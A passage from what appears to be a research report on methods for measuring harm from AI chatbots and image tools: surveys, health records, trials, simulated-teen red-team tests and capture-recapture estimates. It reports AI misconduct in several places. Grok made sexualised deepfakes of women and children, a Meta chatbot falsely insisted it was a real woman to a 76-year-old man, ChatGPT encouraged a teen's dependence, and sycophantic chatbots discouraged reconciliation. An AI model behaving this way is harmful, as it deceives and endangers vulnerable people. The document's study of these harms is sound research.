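All three groups also studied only what Grok posted publicly on X. People could make images privately in Grok's app and on its website, where outsiders could not sample them. Even public posts can be hard to study. Marsh reports in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch into sexual deepfakes on the network, many of which came from tools other than Grok.

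### How X and regulators responded

Women who found sexual images of themselves in the replies to their posts could protest, and some did. Governments in several countries opened investigations. On 8 January, X limited Grok's image creation on the network to paying users. On 14 January, xAI said it had restricted image editing for everyone, according to Reuters' *UK regulator says its X deepfake probe will continue* (2026).

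The restrictions sharply reduced the public images, which victims could see and researchers could measure. By 13 and 14 January, fewer than 10% of Grok's images on X showed people in minimal clothing, according to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026). But Grok's app and website still produced far more explicit images than X had.

Removing the existing images took longer. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still accessible on X on 15 January. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that the platform still hosted explicit material.

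Regulators have been slower to decide. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January, and it was still open in October (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). A European Commission investigation was also unresolved in early December, when the EU's ban on "nudification" tools took effect.

Vergnolle's study of X's own risk assessments helps explain why the company was unprepared. EU law requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. X had published three annual reports, none of which assessed Grok. Their sections on protecting minors dealt mostly with age checks and children's access to X. This focus on children as users overlooks those whose photos other people upload.

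### Asking children whether it has happened to them

A survey can find victims who never reported an image, as long as they know the image exists. In the largest recent survey, the United Nations children's agency (UNICEF), the campaign network ECPAT and the police organisation INTERPOL questioned about 1,000 internet users aged 12 to 17 in each of 11 countries, along with about 1,000 parents or carers. UNICEF's *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (2026) says that at least 1.2 million children had "disclosed" that somebody had turned images of them into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year.

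About 11,000 children took part. The researchers calculated a rate for each country and scaled it up using the number of children and the share who use the internet. The agency's announcement did not include the question's wording, which makes the result harder to compare with other surveys.

In some of the countries, the rate was one child in 25. Some news reports, including one from Inter Press Service, have presented this as the rate for all 11. In a survey of 1,000 children, one in 25 is 40 children, so even with ideal sampling the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 5%. The survey also left out children who do not use the internet, although someone can still photograph them and alter the picture.

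Cubitt, Logos and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,894 Australians aged 16 to 18 for *AI- and non-AI online child sexual victimisation, disclosures and help-seeking*. They asked whether anyone had ever shared sexual images of the respondent online or by phone without consent, and whether an adult had ever asked the respondent online to talk about sex or send sexual images. They then asked those who said yes to either question, "Did any of these incidents involve the use of any AI?"

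| | All | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone shared sexual images without consent | 6.4% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Share of those cases that involved AI | 26.0% | 19.7% | 37.5% |
| Image cases involving AI, as a share of all respondents | 1.7% | 1.5% | 1.9% |

The last row multiplies the first two. Cubitt and colleagues emphasise that boys were more likely than girls to say their case involved AI, but fewer boys had images shared, so the overall rates for boys and girls are close. The 26% is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 17% to 35%.

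The question about AI mentioned altered voices and chatbots as well as images, so some of these cases may not have been deepfakes. But the researchers counted "don't know" as no AI, which probably made the estimate too low. Some respondents may also have been unsure whether a fake picture counted as a sexual image "of you".

Selection may also have biased the survey. The researchers sent 39,196 invitations through an online panel, about 20 for every person in the final sample. They weighted the answers to match the population by age, sex and location, but this cannot correct the bias if victims were more or less willing than others to take part.

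The Australian and United Nations surveys measured different things, so the gap between Australia's 1.7% and the United Nations' one in 25 does not show that Australian children are safer. The Australian survey covered all the years before respondents turned 18 but counted only images that someone had shared. The United Nations survey covered a single year and asked about images that someone had manipulated.

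Nation.Cymru's *60% of children worried about AI being used to make inappropriate images* reports a British survey in which 12% of teenagers aged 13 to 17 said they had seen people their age use AI to make sexual pictures or videos of others. A whole class could have seen the same boy do it, so the percentage cannot be converted into a number of victims.

These surveys cover children, but most of the women in Grok's images appeared to be adults. Researchers need to ask adults directly whether they have been victims, because a survey of public attitudes to deepfakes cannot count victims.

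### How few victims make a formal report

Cubitt and colleagues also asked victims of either kind of online abuse whether they had told anyone. Of the 288 victims, 188 had. Of those 188, 66% told a friend, 43% a parent, 19% an AI chatbot and 13% an authority, such as a teacher, doctor, psychologist, helpline or the police. So only about 9% of all the victims had told an authority.

The researchers highlight that more victims told a chatbot than told an authority, but the difference in this sample, about 35 people to 25, is small enough that chance could explain it. Their report also gives inconsistent figures for the share of victims who told no human, with 35% in the main text and more than two in five in the conclusion.

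Report Remove, a confidential British service run by the Internet Watch Foundation and the helpline Childline, helps under-18s get sexual images of themselves taken down. According to the foundation's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026), the service received 397 reports in 2025 in which the child believed at least some of the images were fake, and 420 such reports in the first half of 2026.

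If 9% of victims used the service, 397 reports would represent about 4,400 cases. The real share is probably lower, because the Australian 9% covers every kind of authority, not just one helpline. If 1% used it, the reports would represent about 40,000 cases. Nobody has measured the rate in Britain, and children may be more willing to report a fake image than a real one.

The rise in reports may also overstate the rise in abuse. The service only began letting children mark images as fake in 2025, and more children may since have learned about the option or about deepfakes. But analysts also confirmed illegal imagery in more reports, 268 in the first half of 2026 compared with 221 in all of 2025.

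### What users say about chatbots

Surveys of users can show how many people turn to chatbots at vulnerable moments. In the Australian survey, 37% of respondents said they had asked AI for advice about their lives at least once a week before turning 18. The figure was 22% for counselling about personal problems and 12% for telling AI about hurtful experiences. The researchers also say that 17% did all three every week, which is impossible if only 12% did the last. The 17% comes from averaging each person's answers, so someone who asked for advice every day could reach the weekly average without ever telling AI about a hurtful experience.

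The New Zealand online safety organisation Netsafe (2026) and two partners surveyed 1,202 people aged 13 to 24. Nine in ten had used generative AI in the past six months, and their uses included emotional support and sexual content. In the United States, the child protection charity Thorn surveyed more than 1,000 children aged 9 to 17. According to Thorn's *As AI becomes part of kids’ response to online harm* (2026), children who had experienced an online sexual interaction were twice as likely to seek help from a chatbot as those who had been bullied online.

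A chatbot that refuses to discuss sexual abuse with a minor could turn away a child who has told nobody else, but one that does discuss it could give bad advice, such as telling the child to keep negotiating with a blackmailer. The surveys show that children are asking, but not what answers they received or what happened next.

Self-reports are good evidence of what people did and how they felt about it, but weaker evidence of harm, because users cannot know how they would have fared without the chatbot. Some have never considered that it might harm them. In a survey of more than 7,000 Irish children aged 8 to 15, many said they had never thought about the risks of sharing information with AI, according to the Irish Examiner's *Children's use of AI has 'exploded' in last 12 months, experts warn*.

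Surveys of current users also miss people who have quit, and those people may be more likely to have been harmed. Suppose 1,000 adults start using a chatbot for mental health support, and it makes 100 of them worse. Of those 100, 60 stop using it, as do 90 of the other 900. A survey of the remaining 850 users would include 40 whom the chatbot had harmed, or just under 5%, although the true rate was 10%. Including former users would help but would still miss anyone who had died or was too ill to answer.

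Surveys of people harmed by refusals, such as the small one by Tang and colleagues, have the same problem.

### Searching psychiatric records

Medical records can include people who would never answer a survey about chatbots. In Denmark, a research group led by the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard has searched psychiatric records for signs of harm connected with chatbots.

A search of this kind usually starts with words such as "ChatGPT" and "chatbot", including common misspellings. Someone then has to read the matching notes, because many mentions are harmless, such as a patient using ChatGPT to write a job application. The researchers keep the notes that describe a possible harm, such as a patient asking ChatGPT whether the neighbours were sending coded messages. Ideally, two people judge each note separately.

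A search of health records can find only the cases that patients or their relatives mention and staff write down. Suppose a chatbot has worsened the delusions of 1,000 patients. If the patient or a relative tells a clinician about it in 300 of those cases, and clinicians record half of these reports, the search can find at most 150 cases.

A mention of a chatbot in a health record does not show that the chatbot caused the problem. For example, a clinician might note that a patient with mania had spent several nights talking to ChatGPT. The conversations may have kept the patient awake and made the mania worse. But mania reduces the need for sleep and makes people talkative, so the illness may have caused the conversations, or each may have contributed to the other.

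The case for causation is stronger if the conversations began before the first symptoms, if the chatbot endorsed the particular delusion the patient developed, and if the patient improved after stopping. It is still not conclusive, since a patient who stops using a chatbot on entering hospital usually starts treatment at the same time. A comparison with similar patients who did not use chatbots would help, though the two groups may differ in other ways.

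Health records also omit people who never receive care, such as those who recover on their own, cannot afford treatment or do not believe they are ill. Even patients may hide the problem from their therapist, as Sophie Rottenberg did.

### Reports from clinicians and families

Clinicians may remember cases that nobody wrote down in a searchable form. Accounts like those of the two psychiatrists who helped write *Technological folie à deux* can alert others to a problem early, but they do not establish how common it is.

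A survey of clinicians would reach more cases, but it would have to count patients rather than clinicians. If 100 psychiatrists say they have seen a patient harmed by a chatbot, there may be fewer than 100 such patients, because several doctors can treat the same person, or more, because one doctor can see several cases. Clinicians who have seen a case are probably more likely to answer the survey, which would make the problem look more common than it is.

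Families can describe what happened at home between appointments. The mother in Utah who complained to the Federal Trade Commission, for example, knew what ChatGPT was telling her son. Relatives may also have records of the conversations, which doctors seldom see. But relatives trying to make sense of a death may overestimate the chatbot's role, or underestimate it if they never find the messages.

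### Older adults and people with disabilities

One family's story has shaped much of the discussion about older users. In 2025, Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man from New Jersey, died from injuries he suffered on his way to meet a Meta chatbot that he believed was a real woman. A stroke years earlier had reduced his ability to focus. In their last messages, the chatbot repeatedly told him it was real and gave him a false address.

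The leaders of the US Senate Special Committee on Aging (2026) described the case in a letter asking the Federal Trade Commission to examine how chatbots affect older adults and people with disabilities. They argue that both groups may face greater risks, for example because ageing can impair memory and disabled people are more often lonely. These are reasons to look for harm, not measurements of it. The letter also cites the nearly $4.9 billion that older Americans reported losing to fraud in 2024, but that total covers all fraud and does not show how much involved AI.

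In a poll cited in the letter, about 55% of people aged 50 and over had used AI they could speak or type to. The senators also mention possible benefits, such as help with taking medicines and living independently. A guardrail that refused health questions could reduce these benefits.

Surveys can easily miss the people of most concern. An online panel is unlikely to include many people with dementia, and a survey of private households usually leaves out care homes. A carer can answer for someone who cannot, but may not know what that person discusses with a chatbot. An online form that does not work with a screen reader also excludes some blind users.

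The Commission's own inquiry into companion chatbots has a similar gap. It asked companies for separate information about children, teenagers and young adults, but grouped everyone aged 25 or older together. A company could therefore answer in full without revealing whether a 76-year-old user faces more danger than a 26-year-old.

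## Experiments with recruited and simulated users

Experiments come closer than surveys and health records to showing how the same person would have fared with a different chatbot, because researchers decide who uses which version. When a situation is too dangerous for volunteers, researchers can pose as vulnerable users or have a language model do it.

### What random assignment fixes

If heavy chatbot users are lonelier than other people, chatbots may have made them lonely, or lonely people may chat more. In a randomised trial, researchers assign participants to different versions of a chatbot at random. Lonely people are then about as likely to land in one group as in another, so a difference at the end that is too large for chance must come from the chatbots. Random assignment also solves the problem that people who seek out a permissive chatbot may differ from those who avoid one.

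Random assignment does not change who takes part, because researchers can assign only people who have agreed to join. Someone in a manic episode is unlikely to sign up for a month of daily questionnaires. Ethics committees also have good reason to exclude the people most at risk, and none should let researchers give a suicidal teenager a chatbot with weaker guardrails. A trial can therefore measure the average effect on its participants correctly and still miss the worst harm.

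### The OpenAI and MIT trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They asked American adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

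Participants had to be over 18 and fluent in English. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 (39%) were in the final sample. The researchers excluded anyone who skipped three days in a row, sent too few messages or answered the surveys late. Someone whose mental health got worse during the month could easily have broken one of these rules, even though none of them was about mental illness.

The differences between the assigned groups were tiny. People with the engaging voice scored 0.03 points lower than text users on a 1-to-4 loneliness scale and 0.11 points lower on a 1-to-5 emotional dependence scale. People assigned personal topics ended up 0.03 points lonelier than those free to choose their topics, but 0.06 points less dependent.

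These estimates compare people who spent the same amount of time chatting, which partly undoes the random assignment. Users of the engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, and text users averaged 4.4. A text user who chatted for six minutes was therefore more eager to chat than most of the text group, and may have differed from a typical voice user in other ways.

The trial also found that people who chatted for longer were lonelier and more dependent at the end, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to chat, so, as in a survey, this result doesn't establish that longer chats caused the difference. The heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours. It had no group without a chatbot, and the researchers acknowledge that holidays or the season could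 explain changes over the month.

The results for vulnerable participants were mixed. People who had used companion chatbots before the trial ended up more dependent than others. But among people who were already relatively dependent after the first week, those who used the engaging voice ended up less dependent than those who used text. A guardrail that made every chatbot colder might therefore hurt some of the people it was meant to protect. These analyses were exploratory, so they are better used to suggest new trials than to justify a policy.

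### Liking a chatbot and benefiting from it

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) varied how friendly a chatbot was by adding a pattern of numbers to the internal calculations of a Llama model. This made the model either more inclined to build a relationship, with jokes, personal stories and claims of emotion, or more formal and distant. The comparison resembles one between a looser and a stricter guardrail on companionship, though the study did not test refusals.

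The researchers recruited 2,028 British adults through Prolific, matched to the census on age, gender and race. Every weekday for four weeks, participants talked to their assigned version for five to ten minutes about either personal matters or British politics. Of the 1,996 who had at least one conversation, 91% completed the trial, so dropouts are a much smaller problem than in the OpenAI and MIT trial.

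| Measure | Friendly versions compared with distant ones |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was (0–100) | 7.4 points higher |
| How likeable it was (0–100) | 5.4 points higher |
| How helpful it was (0–100) | No clear difference |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended (0–100) | 6.0 points higher |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future (0–100) | 5.8 points higher |
| Emotional health after four weeks | No clear difference |
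| Loneliness and social connection after four weeks | No clear difference |

People preferred the friendly versions and grew more attached to them, but using them did not make people healthier. The preference also faded, with the friendly versions' lead in ratings for being engaging falling from 11 points in the first conversation to 4 by the twentieth. A developer who collected ratings only after a first conversation would overestimate how much users would like a friendly chatbot a month later.

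Flattery can also please users while harming the people around them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared flattering and non-flattering chatbots that advised people about a quarrel. Participants rated the flattering one higher for quality and trust and were more willing to use it again. But it made them less willing to repair the quarrel, by 28% in an experiment with a hypothetical chat and by 10% in one with a live chat. It was also less likely to mention the other person's perspective. In a real quarrel, that person might never receive an apology, although the experiments measured willingness, which people don't always act on.

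Whether people act on a chatbot's advice seems to depend on how researchers measure it. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with a representative sample of 2,302 people in Britain. Of those who discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% later reported following its advice, but the advice did not improve their wellbeing. The share was still 60% for severe personal problems and high-stakes recommendations, according to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*.

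In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided, with real money at stake, how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to keep and how much to give to a malaria charity. They preferred the AI's advice to a human's, but neither changed what they did, so a high rating for advice is a poor guide to its effect. Deciding on a donation is very different from deciding whether to leave a husband, so the two results can both be right.

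### How an average can hide serious harm

Kirk and colleagues found no average difference in emotional health between friendly and distant versions, but this result is compatible with serious harm to a small share of people. Their estimate of the difference was zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations. If the friendly versions made 4% of people worse by a full standard deviation, which is a large change, and had no effect on anyone else, the average would fall by only 0.04 standard deviations, which is within that interval.

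Rarer harms are even harder to find. If a chatbot caused a severe crisis in one user in 10,000, a trial of 2,000 people would have an 82% chance of including no such case. Among a billion users, the same rate would mean 100,000 crises.

Looking at individuals can help. Kirk and colleagues tracked how much each person liked the chatbot and how sad they were when the week's conversations ended. In 23% of participants, sadness rose while liking fell, a pattern the researchers treat as an early sign of dependence. They expressed the effect of friendliness as a "number needed to harm", a measure from medicine:

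number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with the exposure − risk without it)

For every 23 people given a friendly version instead of a distant one, one more would show the pattern, an increase from roughly 21% to 25%. When the friendly version discussed personal matters and the distant one discussed politics, one more would show it for every 11 people.

"Harm" is too strong a word here. The researchers sorted people by whether each measure rose or fell over the month, so even small changes could put someone in the group, and nobody diagnosed an addiction. The researchers note that they studied the general population and that vulnerable users may suffer explicit harm.

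### Posing as teenagers in crisis

Researchers cannot ethically put a suicidal child in a trial, but an adult can pose as one when writing to a chatbot. Common Sense Media did this for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), the October report that rated OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for teenagers an "unacceptable risk". OpenAI is among the companies that fund the group, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026).

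Testers sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the teen version launched in August and half afterwards. Most accounts had stated ages from 13 to 17, and some were linked to a parent's account. According to the institute's full report, three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. Testers sent these prompts from accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

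| What the response included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific kind of health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| At least one of these | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

ChatGPT failed to name any professional resource in 26% of cases. This rate had changed little since the launch, by about six prompts out of 201, but the mix of advice had changed more. The share of responses that named a hotline fell from 63% to 3% for depression and rose from 4% to 58% for substance use. ChatGPT also gave a crisis resource for 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), none of which needed one.

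Other guardrails worked. ChatGPT refused sexual role-play and generally gave no instructions for suicide, self-harm or extreme dieting. The psychiatrists and other experts judged much of its crisis advice clinically sound. It was less consistent about friendship and violence. When the user said their friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me." In another test, it declined to act out a scene with a gun but continued it in the next sentence.

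The institute did not calculate how often its testers agreed with one another. It also acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the new teen settings may not have caused the differences.

### The dispute over parental alerts

OpenAI promises to alert a linked parent when a teenager's chats suggest a serious risk. To test this, the researchers opened more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent and posed as four teenagers. One of the four, "Amara", was a 14-year-old with an abusive father, and she asked for a plan to end her life. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and no parent received an alert.

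Accounts that testers had used for weeks produced four alerts. Two came before the launch, one three hours and the other three days after the first serious disclosure. The two after the launch came within an hour. The institute concluded that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is.

OpenAI objected that alerts start only about three hours after the accounts are linked, and that most of the tests may have ended before then. The institute checked and found that some accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. Tom Siegel, who runs the institute, said that several of the accounts linked for longer still produced no alerts, according to NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026).

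Those several accounts are the important evidence. The accounts that did produce alerts had a long history and an old link, so either could explain why the alerts worked. Only a new account with a fully active link can show whether a first disclosure is enough to trigger an alert, and the report does not give the number of such accounts. Even if OpenAI is right about the rest, a parent who linked an account during a crisis would have had no protection for the first few hours. OpenAI added the delay to its help page only after the institute's review.

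A similar dispute arose over age prediction. For seven days, testers used accounts registered to 19-year-olds to discuss puberty, middle school and locker combinations, and even said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age but never switched the accounts to the teen version. OpenAI says its system can take up to two weeks and adds some protections in the meantime (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). The test shows that a child can spend a week in the adult version, but it was too short to show that the switch never happens.

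Tests like these also go out of date quickly. Education Week (2025) reported that when Common Sense Media tested several chatbots in 2025, Meta replied that the tests predated important safety updates. Repeating the same prompts after each update would settle some of these arguments.

### What a failure rate means

A test with simulated users can show whether a guardrail works in a given case without harming a child. One clear failure proves that the guardrail is unreliable, but a single success is much weaker evidence that it works, because a chatbot may answer the same message differently the next time.

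The test cannot measure how often teenagers send ChatGPT messages like the institute's crisis prompts. At a failure rate of 26%, 2,600 messages would go without a referral each week if teenagers sent 10,000, and 26,000 would if they sent 100,000.

The 26% also depends on the mix of prompts. For suicide and self-harm, ChatGPT named at least one professional resource 88% of the time. If most real crises involved these, its overall failure rate would be closer to 12%. Real teenagers may also be harder to recognise, because a frightened child might only hint, whereas the institute's invented teenagers were explicit from the first few messages.

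This difference between cases and totals may explain another disagreement. OpenAI told Fried that its own, larger data showed hotlines appearing more often for under-18s during the test period, although the institute found fewer. Both findings could be true. If the share of crisis messages that get a hotline fell from 33% to 23%, but teenagers sent 50% more such messages, the number of hotlines shown would still rise by about 5%. It would also rise if ChatGPT showed more hotlines to people who did not need them.

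### Language models as stand-ins for people

Human testers are slow, so researchers increasingly have language models play the user. A model can hold thousands of conversations overnight without upsetting anyone. The simulated therapy clients that rewarded harmful encouragement, and so trained a chatbot to give it, were language models. Other tests, such as the comparison of GPT-4o's empathy with its successors', use a fixed script, which is easier to repeat, but the user's messages don't change in response to the chatbot's replies.

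Models still imitate people imperfectly. In SimBench, the best model scored 40.8 out of 100 for predicting how groups answer surveys. Suppose 80% of a group would answer "yes" to a question. Guessing an even split would be wrong by 30 percentage points. A model that removed 40.8% of that error would predict about 62%, making the group look much more divided than it is. It is also easier to check a model's prediction of a group's answers than its imitation of one member through a long conversation.

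A model may also fall out of character. Kirk and colleagues told models in a prompt how friendly to be. When a simulated user asked for a different style halfway through, the models' friendliness shifted by about 4 points on a ten-point scale. Those models were playing chatbots, but a model playing a suicidal teenager could drift in a similar way. Because models tend to be agreeable, the simulated teenager might calm down after one kind reply, which would make the chatbot look better at handling a crisis than it is.

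Guardrails can also distort the simulation. Llama 3.1 8B refused to play some of the women in the simulated abortion survey, and a model trained to avoid discussing self-harm may refuse to play a child who is cutting herself. If it does play her, it may leave out the details that make the conversation dangerous. A model without those guardrails might refuse less often and leave out less, but its portrayal would not necessarily be more accurate.

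These errors matter most for children and people in crisis, because there are few real conversations to compare with the simulated ones. Researchers could ask adults who have recovered from a crisis, and clinicians who treat teenagers, whether simulated messages seem realistic. They could also give human testers and models the same roles and check whether the chatbot fails at the same points with both. Agreement would make the simulations more credible, but the testers' and models' messages could differ in the same ways from what a suicidal fourteen-year-old would write.

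## Estimating harm among people missing from the data

Surveys, records and experiments all leave people out, but researchers can sometimes estimate how many. Epidemiologists and survey statisticians have developed several methods for this. Each relies on an assumption about the missing people that researchers usually cannot test with the data they have.

### Capture-recapture

Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking them and putting them back. If 30% of a second catch have marks, the first catch probably contained about 30% of the fish in the lake. Epidemiologists use the same reasoning with lists of people.

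Suppose a hospital's list of people whom a chatbot harmed has 60 names, a helpline's list has 40, and 12 people are on both. The hospital found 12 of the helpline's 40 cases, or 30%. If it found 30% of all cases, its 60 patients are 30% of the total, so the total is 200:

total = (cases on list 1 × cases on list 2) / cases on both lists = 60 × 40 / 12 = 200

The lists contain 88 different people (60 + 40 − 12), so 112 are missing from both. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* uses a version of the formula that gives the missing number directly, by multiplying the number of people only on one list by the number only on the other, then dividing by the number on both. Here, that gives 48 × 28 / 12 = 112.

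With so few shared cases, chance strongly affects the estimate. *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* uses an adjusted formula that adds one to each count. In the example, this formula gives an estimate of 191, with a 95% confidence interval from about 117 to 265.

The hepatitis study also sets out the conditions for a good estimate. Researchers must define the population clearly and identify entries that refer to the same person. The lists must be independent of each other, and everyone must have the same chance of being on a given list. Even matching entries would be difficult for complaints about chatbots, because the Federal Trade Commission removes names from the complaints it releases.

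### Lists that share their sources

The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor are unlikely to be independent of each other, because they draw on much of the same news.

In an invented example, chatbots seriously harm 1,000 people and newspapers cover 100 of the cases. One database contains 60 of those 100 and the other contains 50, with 30 in both. The formula gives 60 × 50 / 30 = 100, which is the correct number of cases in the newspapers but leaves out the other 900.

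Unequal chances of coverage cause a similar error. Allmendinger and colleagues warn that incident databases over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies. A case involving ChatGPT in English may therefore be likely to appear in both databases, while one involving a small companion app in Thai is unlikely to appear in either. This inflates the overlap between the databases and makes the estimate too low.

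Lum and Ball (2015), in *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence*, examined how much dependence between lists can affect an estimate. US government statisticians had used two lists to estimate killings by police in 2003–2009 and 2011. The lists contained 5,324 deaths, and the statisticians estimated that another 2,103 were missing, for a total of 7,427. They assumed the lists were independent. But in 26 states, one list relied solely on the media to find cases, and killings that attract media attention may also be more likely to reach the other list.

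Researchers cannot measure how strongly two lists depend on each other from those lists alone, so Lum and Ball used estimates from Colombia, Guatemala, Kosovo, Sierra Leone and Syria, where there were at least three lists of killings. If the American lists depended on each other to a similar degree, police killed about 10,000 people, and the original estimate was too low by about 2,600.

Lists can also overlap too little. A list of callers to a children's helpline and a register of adult psychiatric patients would share almost nobody, so the formula would greatly overestimate the total.

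### When a third list does not help

*Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three sources, so that researchers can estimate how the sources depend on one another. This helps, but researchers still need to make an assumption.

*Recapture or Precapture?* (Jones, Hickman and colleagues, 2014) re-examined data on people in England who used opiates or crack cocaine. Records of drug treatment, arrests and probation contained 192,551 people. Four statistical models fitted the overlaps between these records perfectly, but their estimates of the total number of users ranged from 288,000 to 927,000. The usual rule for choosing a model would have selected the one with the highest estimate, which experts considered infeasible.

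Referrals were part of the problem. If the police arrest someone and refer them for treatment, that person appears on both lists, but the treatment service did not find them independently. The same could happen with the helpline and the hospital. If six of the 12 people on both lists went to the hospital only because the helpline sent them, the hospital independently found 54 people, six of whom were also on the helpline's list. The estimate then rises from 200 to 360 (54 × 40 / 6).

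Researchers cannot tell which model is right by checking which fits the data better, because the models disagree about people whom nobody recorded. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2021) advises researchers to state and justify their assumption about those people, and not to publish an estimate if they cannot justify any assumption.

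The assumption is more plausible if researchers choose lists that find cases in different ways. *Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics* (Feldman, Gruskin and colleagues, 2017) used death certificates and a database compiled from news reports. The Bohol researchers merged two official sources that depended heavily on each other, then compared the result with church records. A study of chatbot harms could merge the news-based incident databases into one list and compare it with coroners' records.

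### People whom no list could reach

Zens and Sigman (2026), in *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route*, studied victims who could not report what happened to them. An international database had recorded 25,712 deaths and disappearances on the route from 2014 to 2025. Zens and Sigman sorted its sources into international organisations, governments, charities and the media, and used a model that allowed for links between these sources, such as newspapers repeating a government press release. They estimated that the true total was between 31,922 and 41,413. Their results suggested that incidents with few deaths were the most likely to go unrecorded.

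The estimate covers only deaths that the database could have documented. If some boats sank without leaving any evidence that could reach one of the four kinds of source, the total excludes their passengers.

The hospital and helpline lists have the same limitation. If another 300 harmed people would never contact either service, the true total is 500, but the lists are unchanged and the formula still gives 200.

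### Inverse probability weighting

In the original example, the two lists found 88 of an estimated 200 people, or 44%. *drpop* (2021), which describes software for such estimates, expresses the total as the number of observed cases divided by the probability of observing a case, which here is 88 / 0.44 = 200.

Capture-recapture estimates that probability from the overlap between lists. If researchers already know it from another study, they need only one list, and they can use different probabilities for different people. Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published the general formula in 1952:

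estimated total = the sum, over all reported cases, of 1 / (probability of reporting that case)

For example, a developer receives reports of harm from 50 adults and 10 teenagers. An earlier study found that 10% of harmed adults and 2% of harmed teenagers report the harm. Each adult's report therefore represents 10 people and each teenager's represents 50, so the developer estimates that 500 adults and 500 teenagers were harmed, even though five times as many adults reported it. Reweighting a pool of raters works on the same principle.

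When few harmed people report, a small error in the reporting rate can change the estimate a lot. If 1% of harmed teenagers report it rather than 2%, the estimate for teenagers doubles to 1,000. One false report from a teenager adds 50 people to the estimate at the 2% rate and 100 at the 1% rate. Even if the estimated number is right, the typical injury will look milder than it is if the most badly hurt teenagers report least often.

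Like reweighting, the method cannot account for people whose probability of reporting is zero. Young children who cannot describe what happened, and whose parents don't know about it, add nothing to the total because no one reports the harm.

Mengesha and colleagues estimate the number of victims of a type of cryptocurrency investment scam that the FBI associates with AI-generated media. The FBI received about 42,000 complaints about these scams in 2024. Older surveys suggest that about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a US consumer organisation. That is roughly one complaint for every 20 victims, so the researchers estimate that there were around 850,000 victims.

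The figure depends heavily on the 4.8% complaint rate. If 10% of victims complained, there were 420,000 victims, and if 2% did, there were 2.1 million. The surveys date from 2005 to 2017 and covered many kinds of fraud. Someone who has lost their savings may be more likely to complain than someone who has lost $30. It is unclear how many of the scams used deepfakes. The researchers had low confidence in the estimate.

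### Upper and lower bounds

A researcher can calculate the lowest and highest totals that the data allow instead of guessing the reporting rate. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach for surveys and other studies with missing answers.

Suppose 10% of a chatbot's users answer a survey, and 5% of those who answer say that the chatbot harmed them. These people make up 0.5% of all users (10% × 5%). The survey contains no information about the 90% who did not answer, so the true rate could be anywhere from 0.5%, if the chatbot harmed none of them, to 90.5%, if it harmed all of them.

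lowest rate = response rate × rate among respondents

highest rate = lowest rate + (1 − response rate)

Sending the survey to more people would not narrow this range if 90% of them still did not answer. The survey's figure of 5% is correct only if the people who did not answer were harmed at the same rate as those who did.

A range from 0.5% to 90.5% is too wide to be much use, but a reasonable assumption can narrow it. If the survey asked about harm from bad medical advice, we can reasonably assume that the chatbot harmed only users who discussed their health with it. If the company's logs show that only 12% of users ever did, the upper limit falls from 90.5% to 12%.

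| Assumption | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 90.5% |
| Only users who discussed their health could suffer this harm | 0.5% | 12% |
| People who did not answer suffered harm at least as often as those who did | 5% | 90.5% |
| Both of these assumptions | 5% | 12% |

The assumption about health conversations is easy to defend because the company can check its logs, though it would not hold for third-party victims. The assumption about people who did not answer is more doubtful, because some may have been too ill to reply, but angry users may have been especially keen to take part.

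How narrow the range must be depends on the decision. A developer that would tighten a guardrail if the rate were above 4% could act on a range of 5% to 12%, but would need more evidence if the range were 0.5% to 12%.

### Asking people about their friends

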